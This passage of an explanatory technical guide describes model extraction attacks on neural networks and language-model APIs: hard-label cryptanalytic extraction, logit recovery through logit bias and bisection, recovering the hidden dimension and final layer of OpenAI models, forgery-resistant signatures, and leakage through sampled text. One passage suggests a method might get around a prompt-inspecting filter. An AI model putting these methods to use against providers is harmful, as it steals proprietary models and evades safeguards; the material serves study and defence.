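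3. The line where the two flat surfaces meet lies in the plane at which the neuron switches. The plane could still rotate around that line, like a door on its hinge. A second bend caused by the same neuron elsewhere fixes its position and gives the neuron's weights up to an unknown factor.
4. The attacker works out on which side of the plane the neuron is active. Neurons in later layers change faster on the active side, by a factor of about 1.2 on average, so the next bend tends to come sooner there.

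A single comparison of this last kind can be wrong, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many bends. For the worst neuron in the researchers' test, only 59% of comparisons pointed to the correct side. If 55% were correct, 99% confidence would take about 1,000 comparisons.

The researchers applied the method to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons across four hidden layers, and 935,370 parameters. The best earlier method for hard labels had worked only on networks with up to four neurons, and would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps on this one. The classifier's accuracy is 52%, which is weak by modern standards.

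The demonstration did not steal a complete network from labels alone. When the researchers attacked a layer, they assumed they had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They calculated the boundary's tilt directly from the network instead of measuring it with queries. They also left out the time needed to sort bends by neuron, which would take weeks for a million bends using the simplest method.

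*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the claim in the original paper's title that the work grows only polynomially with the network's size. A neuron that is almost always active rarely switches, so it causes almost no bends. Even one such neuron can block the attack, and seeing it switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports label-only tests on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, an early image network. The label-only test on a network with 3,072 inputs was only partial.

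Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any real number as an input, and that the network computes with high precision. Three papers from September 2026 address some of the remaining gaps. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) is about running the attack from start to finish, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) is about attacking networks whose architecture is unknown. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

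This method doesn't fit *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers multiply input-dependent values together and apply softmax inside the network as well as at the end. Their formula is therefore not linear between switches, and the boundary has no flat surfaces whose tilt and bends could reveal individual neurons. Token inputs also prevent bisection because there is nothing between two tokens to test.

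## Can the full probability distribution be rebuilt from a restricted API?

An attacker can change a prompt only in whole tokens, but some APIs offer a logit bias setting that lets the attacker keep the prompt fixed and raise or lower one token's logit in small steps. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to recover the logits of a whole vocabulary from APIs that return five log-probabilities, one, or none. Attacks on a model's weights and on hidden prompts can start from these logits.

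The attacker needs only the differences between the logits, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If the attacker sets the top token's logit to 0 and knows how far below it every other logit is, the softmax gives every probability.

### Five log-probabilities

Suppose the toy spam filter from the first section returns log-probabilities for only its top two tokens, "Yes" and "No". "Unsure", with a logit of −1, never appears. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to it, which raises its logit to 9. The API now returns "Unsure" with a log-probability of −0.0035 and "Yes" with −6.0035.

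The attacker leaves "Yes" unbiased and uses it as a *reference token*, R. Let z stand for the original logits, y for the returned log-probabilities, i for the biased token, B for the bias and S for the sum of all the exponentials after the bias. The softmax gives

y_i = z_i + B − log S

y_R = z_R − log S

The attacker doesn't know S, but subtracting one line from the other removes it:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

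In the example, −6.0035 + 0.0035 + 10 = 4, which is the gap between logits of 3 and −1. Carlini and colleagues print B with a minus sign, which would make the gap −16. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) derived the same method independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and gave the correct sign.

If an API returns five log-probabilities per query, one is for the reference token and the other four reveal new logits. Recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for just one position in one text. Carlini and colleagues found that the recovered logits agreed with the true ones to an average of 23.0 bits.

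The attacker can also use all five places for new tokens, with no reference token. Since the probabilities of the whole vocabulary add up to one, the attacker can still calculate the biased tokens' original probabilities. The calculation depends on the small share of probability that the bias leaves to all the other tokens. If the bias on "Unsure" were 100, the other three tokens would share about 3 × 10⁻⁴² of the probability, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round the probability of "Unsure" to exactly one. The reference method would still work, because the log-probability of "Yes" would be a readable −96. In theory, the method without a reference takes 0.2 queries per logit. In practice it took 0.64, because the researchers sometimes had to adjust the bias and query again, and it reached only 11.5 bits of precision.

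Requesting longer replies is a more useful way to save queries. If the attacker strongly biases one token, the model outputs it repeatedly, and the API returns log-probabilities at each position. Each position follows a slightly longer text and so acts as a separate prompt, which lets the attacker measure the same four tokens' logits for several prompts in one query. Ten repetitions yield 40 logits.

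All of this assumes that identical queries get identical answers. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned slightly different values for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Combining logits from different copies would corrupt the result. The researchers therefore left the same two tokens unbiased in every query. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two, so they could use it to identify which version of the distribution a reply came from. This leaves only three places in each reply for new tokens, and the attacker has to keep querying until one version is complete. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that four versions would raise the number of calls needed for one distribution from 25,000 to 133,000.

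### One log-probability

Carlini and colleagues also considered an API that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. They thought this was stricter than anything a provider would use in practice. A bias of −1 can't make a hidden token the top one, but it lowers that token's probability and slightly raises the probability of every other token, including the top one.

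Let N be the sum of the exponentials without any bias, and p the hidden token's probability. The token contributes pN to the sum. A bias of −1 divides that contribution by e, so the new sum is

N′ = N × (1 + (1/e − 1) × p)

The top token's own logit hasn't changed. Its log-probability therefore moves only because the sum has shrunk. If y_top is its value without the bias and y′_top its value with it, then

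y_top − y′_top = log(N′/N) = log(1 + (1/e − 1) × p)

and solving for p gives

p = (exp(y_top − y′_top) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

If the hidden token has a probability of 0.01, the sum shrinks by 0.63% and a top probability of 0.500 rises to 0.503. The attacker can reuse the result of the unbiased query for every token, so each further token requires one query.

The change is small, so the method is sensitive to rounding. An attacker who saw only the rounded values 0.500 and 0.503 would calculate p as 0.0094 instead of 0.01. For a token with a one-in-a-million probability, the top probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.5000003. Most tokens in a vocabulary are very unlikely, so this sensitivity matters a good deal. Carlini and colleagues measured 6.1 bits of precision for this method, the lowest of their six.

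### No log-probabilities

At a temperature of 0, the server always outputs the token with the highest logit. An attacker who sees only that token has a hard label, and can measure a logit by bisection, just as they would measure the distance to a decision boundary.

In the spam filter, the logit of "Maybe" is 3 below that of "Yes", so "Maybe" becomes the output only if the attacker adds a bias above 3 to it. If the attacker starts with a range of 0 to 100 and halves it with each query, ten queries leave a range about 0.1 wide that contains 3. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already described this search in *Language Model Inversion*, where they used the recovered probabilities to reconstruct prompts. They search for each token separately, so the total number of queries is the size of the vocabulary times the number of bits of precision.

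Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this search takes 800,000 calls for 100,000 tokens at a precision of one millionth. That figure seems to use a base-10 logarithm. But repeatedly halving a range of 100 until it is one millionth wide takes about 27 calls per token, or 2.7 million in all.

Searching for one token at a time is inefficient because each reply reveals only whether that token won, which is at most one bit. OpenAI's API accepted biases on up to 300 tokens in one query. If an attacker biases 300 tokens, the output is one of at least 301 possible tokens and can carry about 8.2 bits. It also shows that the winning token's biased logit is at least as high as each of the others, which gives 300 inequalities. Carlini and colleagues used these inequalities to calculate the range in which each logit could still lie.

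The first version of the attack set each token's bias so that the middle of its remaining range would tie with the top token. Each of the 300 tokens then had an even chance of beating the top token, so the top token almost never won, and the attacker rarely learned an upper limit for the others. The next version lowered the biases so that, at the start, a token beat the top token only if its logit was in the highest 1.9% of its range. This gave all 301 tokens, including the top token, about the same chance of winning, which maximized the information in each reply. The change raised the precision from 15.7 to 18.0 bits and reduced the number of queries.

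The table lists Carlini and colleagues' measurements for all six methods. The last column multiplies the queries per logit by 100,000.

| Log-probabilities returned | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Five | No reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| One | Change in the top token | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
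| None | Bisection, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| None | Many tokens, biases set to midpoints | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| None | Many tokens, equal chances of winning | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

Withholding log-probabilities therefore raises the number of queries about fifteenfold, from 25,000 to 370,000, if the attacker uses the best method in each case. There is limited room to improve on the last row. Carlini and colleagues calculated the minimum number of queries per logit by dividing the information in a logit by the 8.2 bits that one reply can carry. For 18 bits of precision, the minimum is about 3.0. This calculation assumes that logits are spread evenly over a range of 100. Real logits probably cluster, and a search that exploited this could need fewer queries.

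### Reusing distributions the attacker already has

The totals in the table apply to a single distribution, and the attacker has to start again for each new prompt. Finlayson and colleagues found a way to recover later distributions with much less work. The logits can't vary independently, because they all come from the much shorter hidden vector. If that vector has 4,096 entries, an attacker who has complete distributions for 4,096 suitably different prompts can calculate all the logits of any new distribution from only about 4,096 of them.

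With five log-probabilities per query, this shortcut reduces the number of calls needed to recover a new distribution from at least 20,000 to about 800. The initial collection takes about 100 million calls with the reference method, but the researchers estimated that it would cost only $512 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. Attackers could also share the collected data. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a provider can't rely on the slowness of bisection, since the same shortcut works without log-probabilities.

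The collection is useful only while the provider keeps using the same final layer. OpenAI lists the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Finlayson and colleagues studied as deprecated, with a shutdown date of 23 October 2026.

### What stays unknown without logit bias

Every method so far for rebuilding the full distribution needs logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no way to do it without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues suggested that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits over a series of queries, but they didn't develop such an attack. Repeated sampling gives estimates of the probabilities of the more likely tokens.

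*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines which distributions could have produced the top-K reply an attacker receives. It measures the difference between two distributions by *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any group of tokens. The ambiguity of a reply is the largest such distance between any two distributions that fit it. An ambiguity of 0 means that the reply determines the distribution completely.

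The result depends on whether the API returns *unnormalised* scores, such as raw logits, or *normalised* ones, such as log-probabilities. Suppose the spam filter returns logits of 3 for "Yes" and 2 for "No". The attacker knows only that "Maybe" and "Unsure" score no higher than 2. If they have almost no probability, "Yes" has 73% and "No" has 27%. If both tie with "No" at 2, they have 35% between them and "Yes" has only 48%, so the ambiguity is 0.35.

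If the filter returns log-probabilities instead, the attacker can convert them to 69.6% and 25.6%, and nearly all of that ambiguity disappears. The softmax divides by a sum that includes the hidden tokens, so their combined share must be the missing 4.7%. The attacker still doesn't know how "Maybe" and "Unsure" split that share. Either token could have all of it, so the remaining ambiguity is 0.047.

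For unnormalised scores, Nie and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is exactly

U = (V − K) × e^τ / (Z + (V − K) × e^τ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest score the API reveals, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the revealed scores. The attacker can calculate U from a single reply.

The hidden tokens' combined probability can be very large because there are so many of them. Suppose an API reveals the top 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 151,936, and the exponential of the twentieth score is 1/15,000 of the sum of the exponentials of all 20 revealed scores. If each of the 151,916 hidden tokens tied with the twentieth, together they would have about ten times the weight of the revealed tokens, or 91% of the probability.

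Nie and colleagues calculated U for 3,200 prompt positions on the open model Qwen3-0.6B, which they had trained further on school-level maths problems. At K = 20, U averaged 0.908 for unnormalised scores. If the API returns normalised log-probabilities instead, the ambiguity is the hidden tokens' actual share of the probability, which averaged 0.176. Revealing more tokens reduces U for unnormalised scores only slowly, from 0.984 at K = 5 to 0.809 at K = 100.

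OpenAI returns log-probabilities, so the lower figure applies to its API. It means that the attacker knows the exact probabilities of the top 20 tokens, but that two distributions consistent with the reply could put the remaining 17.6% of the probability on entirely different tokens. The 0.908 is also a poor estimate of an attacker's typical error, since no real model gives 150,000 hidden tokens the same score.

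An attacker who must settle on one distribution can choose one between the extremes. Nie and colleagues calculated how well this can work in the worst case. They used *KL divergence*, which measures how much worse a guess predicts the next token than the true distribution does, and is 0 for a perfect guess. For an ambiguity of 0.908, no guess based on a single reply can guarantee a divergence below 0.538.

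Prior knowledge can narrow the range of possible distributions. If the attacker knows which open model the provider started from and assumes that further training raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the average ambiguity for unnormalised scores at K = 20 falls from 0.908 to 0.492. With a limit of 5, it falls only to 0.752. Nie and colleagues checked the assumption against the full logits and found that at 21% of positions, at least one hidden token's logit had risen by more than 5, so an attacker who relied on the assumption would sometimes rule out the true distribution.

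Nie and colleagues report the ambiguity for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion. The Llama model's figure for unnormalised scores at K = 20 was 0.942. The 0.176 figure depends on how confident a model is and on the text it is given, so it could be quite different for a large commercial model. The formulas hold for models of any size.

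The analysis also treats each position separately, although a real model's logits all depend on the same weights. Stored distributions of the kind Finlayson and colleagues describe would add constraints, but 20 log-probabilities can't determine a hidden vector with 4,096 entries. High ambiguity doesn't necessarily protect a model from copying, because Nie and colleagues found that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without matching its probabilities.

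### What OpenAI has closed

OpenAI's API once had an *echo* option that repeated the prompt in the reply. When customers also requested log-probabilities, the API returned them for every position in the prompt, which would have made the reference method much cheaper. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two in 2023.

After the researchers disclosed their attack, OpenAI also stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. Customers noticed in early March 2024. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities. Another, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March and noted that the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of 5.

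OpenAI's documentation confirms only part of this. The API reference still lists logit bias, and a help article still explains how to use it to ban a word. The reference describes how logit bias affects the model's choice of tokens but doesn't mention returned log-probabilities. The evidence that logit bias no longer changes them comes from customers and from Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI. Carlini and colleagues don't say how Google changed its API.

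The change defeats the reference method and the top-token method, which rely on how a bias alters the returned log-probabilities. Bisection still works because it needs only the chosen token. Carlini and colleagues developed methods that don't use log-probabilities for this situation.

Bisection is harder on recent reasoning models. OpenAI tells customers to leave out the temperature setting when GPT-6 models reason, so an attacker can't force the model to choose the top-scoring token. Near a tie, the output would vary from one query to the next, and the attacker would need a search method that tolerates noise. The model may also write a different reasoning trace each time, which changes the logits for the answer even though the prompt is the same.

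The precision of bisection also depends on which bias values the API accepts. One edition of OpenAI's reference lists each bias as an integer. If the server enforced this, bisection could only narrow a logit to a range one unit wide, leaving a token's odds against the top token uncertain by a factor of e, about 2.7. But the same entry describes the effect of values between −1 and 1, so the server may accept fractions.

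## What do output probabilities reveal about the model itself?

An attacker who has recovered the logits for a few thousand prompts can calculate the model's hidden dimension and most of the information in its final matrix, W. Carlini and colleagues did this to two OpenAI models for less than $20. The calculation uses the same dependence between logits that lets an attacker recover later distributions with fewer queries.

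### A plane inside a larger space

Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b. W has one row per token:

| Token | Row of W | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | a |
| No | (0, 1) | b |
| Maybe | (1, 1) | a + b |

If the hidden vector is (2, 1) for one prompt, the logits are 2, 1 and 3. If the hidden vector is (1, 3) for a second prompt, the logits are 1, 3 and 4. A third prompt with a hidden vector of (5, 5) gives 5, 5 and 10, which is twice the first set of logits plus the second. Every other set of logits is also a combination of the first two. On a three-dimensional graph, they all lie on one plane, so the model can never return logits of 2, 1 and 5, which are off that plane.

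The same holds for larger models. If the hidden vector has h entries, every reply is a combination of h suitable earlier replies, however many tokens the vocabulary has.

APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant that changes with each prompt. This can add one spurious dimension to the replies, which the attacker removes by subtracting each reply's average from all its values. The subtraction also removes one dimension from the space of possible replies. This doesn't matter with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but with only three tokens it would leave nothing to discover, because every reply would lie on the same plane whatever the model.

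### Counting the dimensions

The attacker puts the replies in a table, one row per prompt, and computes the table's *singular values*, which measure how far the replies spread along perpendicular directions. For the three replies above, the singular values are 13.7, 1.5 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden dimension is 2.

Real replies contain rounding errors, so none of the singular values is exactly zero. If the last logit were returned as 10.01 instead of 10, the third singular value would be about 0.002. The attacker therefore looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring values. Here the first is 9 times the second, but the second is more than 600 times the third.

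The attacker can find the hidden dimension, h, by adding queries until the number of large singular values stops growing. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number stopped growing at about 2,048. The attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

The researchers checked the method on six models with published weights:

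| Model | Actual hidden dimension | Recovered dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

GPT-2 Small has 768 entries in its hidden vector, but when researchers inspected the vectors for 10,000 queries, they found that the vectors spanned only 757 dimensions. At higher numerical precision, all 768 appeared, although the last dozen or so were very weak. The extraction method had measured how many dimensions the model effectively uses.

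An attacker can also use the singular values to tell how a model normalises its hidden vectors (rescales them before the last layer). The two common methods are *LayerNorm* and *RMSNorm*. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed list of learned numbers, which restores it. If the attacker subtracts the average reply over all prompts, this list cancels and the number of significant singular values drops by one. The number doesn't drop with RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw the drop in the replies of OpenAI's ada and babbage.

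### Recovering the last layer

The same calculation produces a matrix with the dimensions of W, but this matrix equals W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

In the toy case, a second model could have the rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). With a hidden vector of (1, 1), it would return 2, 1 and 3, as the first model does with (2, 1). An attacker who sees only the replies can't tell which model produced them. But the attacker does learn relations between the rows that hold in both models, such as the row for "Maybe" being the sum of the other two.

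Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can remove the ambiguity entirely, because rotating the hidden vectors and adjusting every layer to match would produce a model with a different W but identical replies. In principle, the normalisation allows only rotations and reflections, which would roughly halve the number of unknowns in G, but the researchers had no efficient way to exploit this. Even so, G is small compared with W. For Pythia-1.4B, W has about 103 million entries and G about 4 million.

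The researchers measured accuracy on the open models by using the real W to find the best G and then calculating the remaining error. The error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then attacked five models available on 1 January 2024. They rebuilt the logits using the reference-token method and its repeated outputs.

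| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment, and then deleted the data.

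Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full distributions in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and because faulty replies can only add dimensions. If so, around 500 of the replies, or 8 to 9%, were faulty. That is possible, but the power-of-two argument is weak, since babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has 1,600. From the guessed dimension, they also guessed that the model has about 7 billion active parameters.

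Carlini and colleagues write in a post about their work that they discovered the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google limited the combined use of logit bias and log-probabilities after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't apply to its models.

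The changes made the attack more expensive but still possible. To find a hidden dimension of 4,096, an attacker needs just over 4,096 logits for each of just over 4,096 prompts, or about 17 million logits in all. At the rates Carlini and colleagues measured, this takes about 4 million queries with the reference-token method and 62 million without log-probabilities. The 62 million figure applies only where a customer can still set logit bias and make the model output its top-scoring token.

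### Recognising a model by its replies

The subspace that contains a model's replies also works as a *signature* that identifies the model, because two different models almost never have the same subspace. An auditor can therefore check whether a complete set of logits fits a given model without knowing the prompt. The auditor finds the combination of the model's known replies closest to those logits and measures the difference.

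Finlayson and colleagues tested this with a reply from Pythia-70M, one of the smaller Pythia models, saved after 120,000 training steps. The reply fitted that version of the model but not the versions saved before and after it, or any of the similar models they tried.

Customers could use this to detect updates that a provider hasn't announced. Finlayson and colleagues suggest the following interpretations:

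| Logits for a fixed prompt | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or training that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA, a cheap type of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

The LoRA row is still only a proposal, because they left an efficient way of detecting such a change to future work.

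The subspace could also expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A hidden prompt can disguise the style of the model's replies, but it doesn't change W. If the subspaces matched, that would be strong evidence against the company. A mismatch would do little to clear it, since slight fine-tuning is enough to change the subspace.

An audit needs the same full logits as the attack, so when OpenAI and Google blocked the attack, they also made it harder for customers to check which model they were getting.

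### Signatures that are harder to forge

Anyone who can find a model's subspace can also forge replies that lie in it. In the toy case, a forger who has noticed that "Maybe" is always "Yes" plus "No" can write down 0.6 for "Yes", 0.6 for "No" and 1.2 for "Maybe", and the reply will pass the test.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) adds a second test. Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer. The possible vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which W stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. If the toy model's hidden vectors all have length 1, (0.6, 0.8) is a possible vector. The forged reply would require (0.6, 0.6), which has length 0.85, so the reply fails the test.

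The researchers tested this on replies from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss. They first moved each model's replies into the other models' subspaces, which amounts to forging the first signature. The model that had produced each reply still fit it best, by several orders of magnitude.

A forger would have to find the ellipse, which takes far more data than finding the subspace. Two replies are enough to find the toy model's plane, but finding its ellipse takes five. In general, finding an ellipse in h dimensions takes h(h + 3)/2 replies, or about 8.4 million for a hidden dimension of 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the researchers estimated that this would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and GPT-4 Turbo's prices, they estimated over $16 million. They assumed that logit bias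 gives access to any token's log-probability, so the real cost may be higher now that OpenAI has separated logit bias from log-probabilities.

The forger then has to fit the ellipse to the data. Doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the fitting time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with a hidden dimension of 64, and extrapolate that doing the same for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They present this only as a rough guide, and they can't rule out a faster method of forgery.

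They propose that providers share their ellipse with a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the reply's log-probabilities against the ellipse. But the test covers only one token position at a time, so a forger could collect genuine log-probabilities from many replies and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out any text. To detect this, they suggest checking whether each distribution is consistent with the text before it, since log-probabilities contain a lot of information about the prompt.

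### Signatures from token order

Both of these signatures need numerical scores. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. A model with a short hidden vector can produce only some of the possible orders. In the paper's small example, with seven tokens and a hidden dimension of 3, the model can produce 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. This share shrinks extremely fast as models grow.

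The complete ranking of tokens is a very sensitive signature of a model. A single training step on a version of Pythia-70M changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, but the changed model could not have produced any of the 100 complete rankings taken from the original. Storing the weights at a lower precision also changed the signature completely. An auditor could therefore detect a change but couldn't tell from the signature alone whether it mattered to customers.

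Shorter rankings identify a model less precisely. To distinguish two versions of Pythia-70M, one trained on data with duplicate documents removed and one on the original data, the researchers needed the top 370 tokens for half of the rankings. For one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, they needed the top 2,481 tokens to rule out the model's instruction-tuned version. OpenAI's API returns at most the top 20 tokens.

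Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a W that can produce a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in *NP*, a class that includes many problems with no known fast solution. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and they don't know how hard a typical case is. It also covers only a forger who tries to build a matching W, and whether someone could forge individual rankings without one is an open question.

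Rankings can still leak an approximate W. If two tokens tend to move up and down the rankings together across many prompts, their rows in W are probably similar. Under certain assumptions about the hidden vectors, an attacker can treat each token's rank as if it were a logit and compute singular values as before. On Pythia-70M, this revealed the hidden dimension and a rough version of W, although the assumptions hold only approximately. This version of W was much too inaccurate to forge the signature.

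If customers can ban tokens, an attacker can recover a ranking that the API doesn't list by noting the top token, banning it, querying again and continuing down the ranking. This would be slow. One of the researchers' tests used 65,536 rankings of 50,304 tokens, which would take about 3.3 billion queries to collect this way. If the API also limited the number of bans, the attacker would get only the top of each ranking.

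For Pythia-70M, the researchers found that an API could return between about 370 and 16,000 tokens in order and reveal the signature without revealing W more accurately than a similar public model would. They suggest limiting the number of tokens returned to the hidden dimension, which would disclose that dimension but protect the weights.

### How much harm can one layer do?

The last layer's weight matrix, W, is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million entries, or 0.4% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. But the hidden dimension gives a rival a clue to the model's size, and knowing the layer might help with other attacks or reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that the benefits of auditing outweigh these harms, partly because knowing the dimension doesn't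 help a competitor improve its own model.

The method doesn't extend to the layer before. It requires the logits to equal a matrix multiplied by the hidden vector. Earlier layers also contain *nonlinear* steps, for which combining inputs doesn't combine the outputs in the same way, and even one such step makes the algebra invalid. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this. The later work on signatures also concerns only the end of the network.

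Another line of research tries to copy a model's behaviour without recovering its layers. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) builds tables in which each row is a prompt and each column is a possible continuation plus one next token. Each cell contains that token's logit after the prompt and continuation. A row therefore describes how the model would respond to many possible continuations of the prompt. In a wide range of open models, combinations of relatively few rows approximate all the others. The size of W doesn't explain this, because W limits only the logits for a single next token.

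"Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models" shows how to continue a prompt without sending it to the model. The paper arranges the model's logits in a matrix with a row for each prompt, and expresses the target prompt's row as a combination of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. Querying the model on those other prompts and combining their logits in the same way produces the continuation. On OLMo-1B, the result was closer to the model's real output than several alternatives, including the output of earlier versions of the model. Such a method might get around a filter that inspects prompts.

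A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), proves that an attacker can learn an entire model of this type in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its size. The attacker must be able to send any sequence and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. Learning the model from sampled text alone is probably intractable in the worst case.

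The proof also requires the approximation error to fall like 1/d^C, where d is the number of combined rows and C is some large constant. On the open model OLMo2-1B, Golowich and colleagues measured an error that fell like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rows. They also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, their copy wrote mostly readable sentences, with errors such as "soundly looked down the newspaper".

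## How does graded information leak through text alone?

The attacks in the last two sections mostly rely on log-probabilities or a logit bias. A customer who receives only text can still find out how strongly a model favours an answer by counting how often each reply comes up, asking the model to rate its confidence, or asking it to compare two inputs. Some providers have also returned a numerical score through a separate fine-tuning service.

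### Counting replies

Suppose a model outputs "Yes" with probability p. If an attacker sends the same prompt n times, the share of "Yes" replies is an estimate of p. Its *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.3 and 100 replies, the standard error is √(0.21/100), or about 0.046, and about 95% of estimates fall between 0.21 and 0.39. Halving the error takes four times as many replies, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,100 replies.

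An attacker can also use frequencies to estimate the gap between two tokens' logits, which is the temperature times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For "Yes" and "No" in the toy spam filter, 100 replies at temperature 1 give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.23.

Sampling works badly for rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 replies, and estimating its probability to within 10% takes about 100,000 replies.

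Rough probability estimates are enough for some purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model descends from a particular training run, which only requires ranking passages by the probability the model assigns to their next token. In a trial on the open model OLMo-7B, the estimates correlated with the true probabilities at 0.71 after one sample per passage, 0.85 after four and 0.92 after sixteen. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) uses the probability that a model answers "yes" to follow-up questions, and reports that averages over repeated replies worked about as well as the actual probabilities.

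*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes the same substitute for log-probabilities with Gemini and Claude, which didn't provide them. Its formula takes the logarithm of each token's frequency, so the result is infinite if even one token never appears in the sample.

### Near-ties

Lowering the temperature usually removes the information in the frequencies, because the model then gives the same reply every time. The exception is a prompt for which two tokens are almost tied. If the gap between the two logits is δ and the temperature is T, the leading token comes up with probability

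1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.01 between their logits. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an attacker needs about 40,000 replies to bring the standard error down to the size of that change. At a temperature of 0.01, the share rises from 50% to 73%, and about five replies are enough.

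In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used near-ties to detect when a provider has altered a model without telling its customers. They tested 131 commercial endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider. They sent each very short prompt three times at a temperature of 0 and kept the prompts that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 73% of endpoints when they tried 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76% when they tried 2,000. This rose to 78% when they included endpoints where the model had to reason before answering.

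In theory, two logits are almost never exactly equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties that occur in practice to rounding and to small variations in how servers run the computation.

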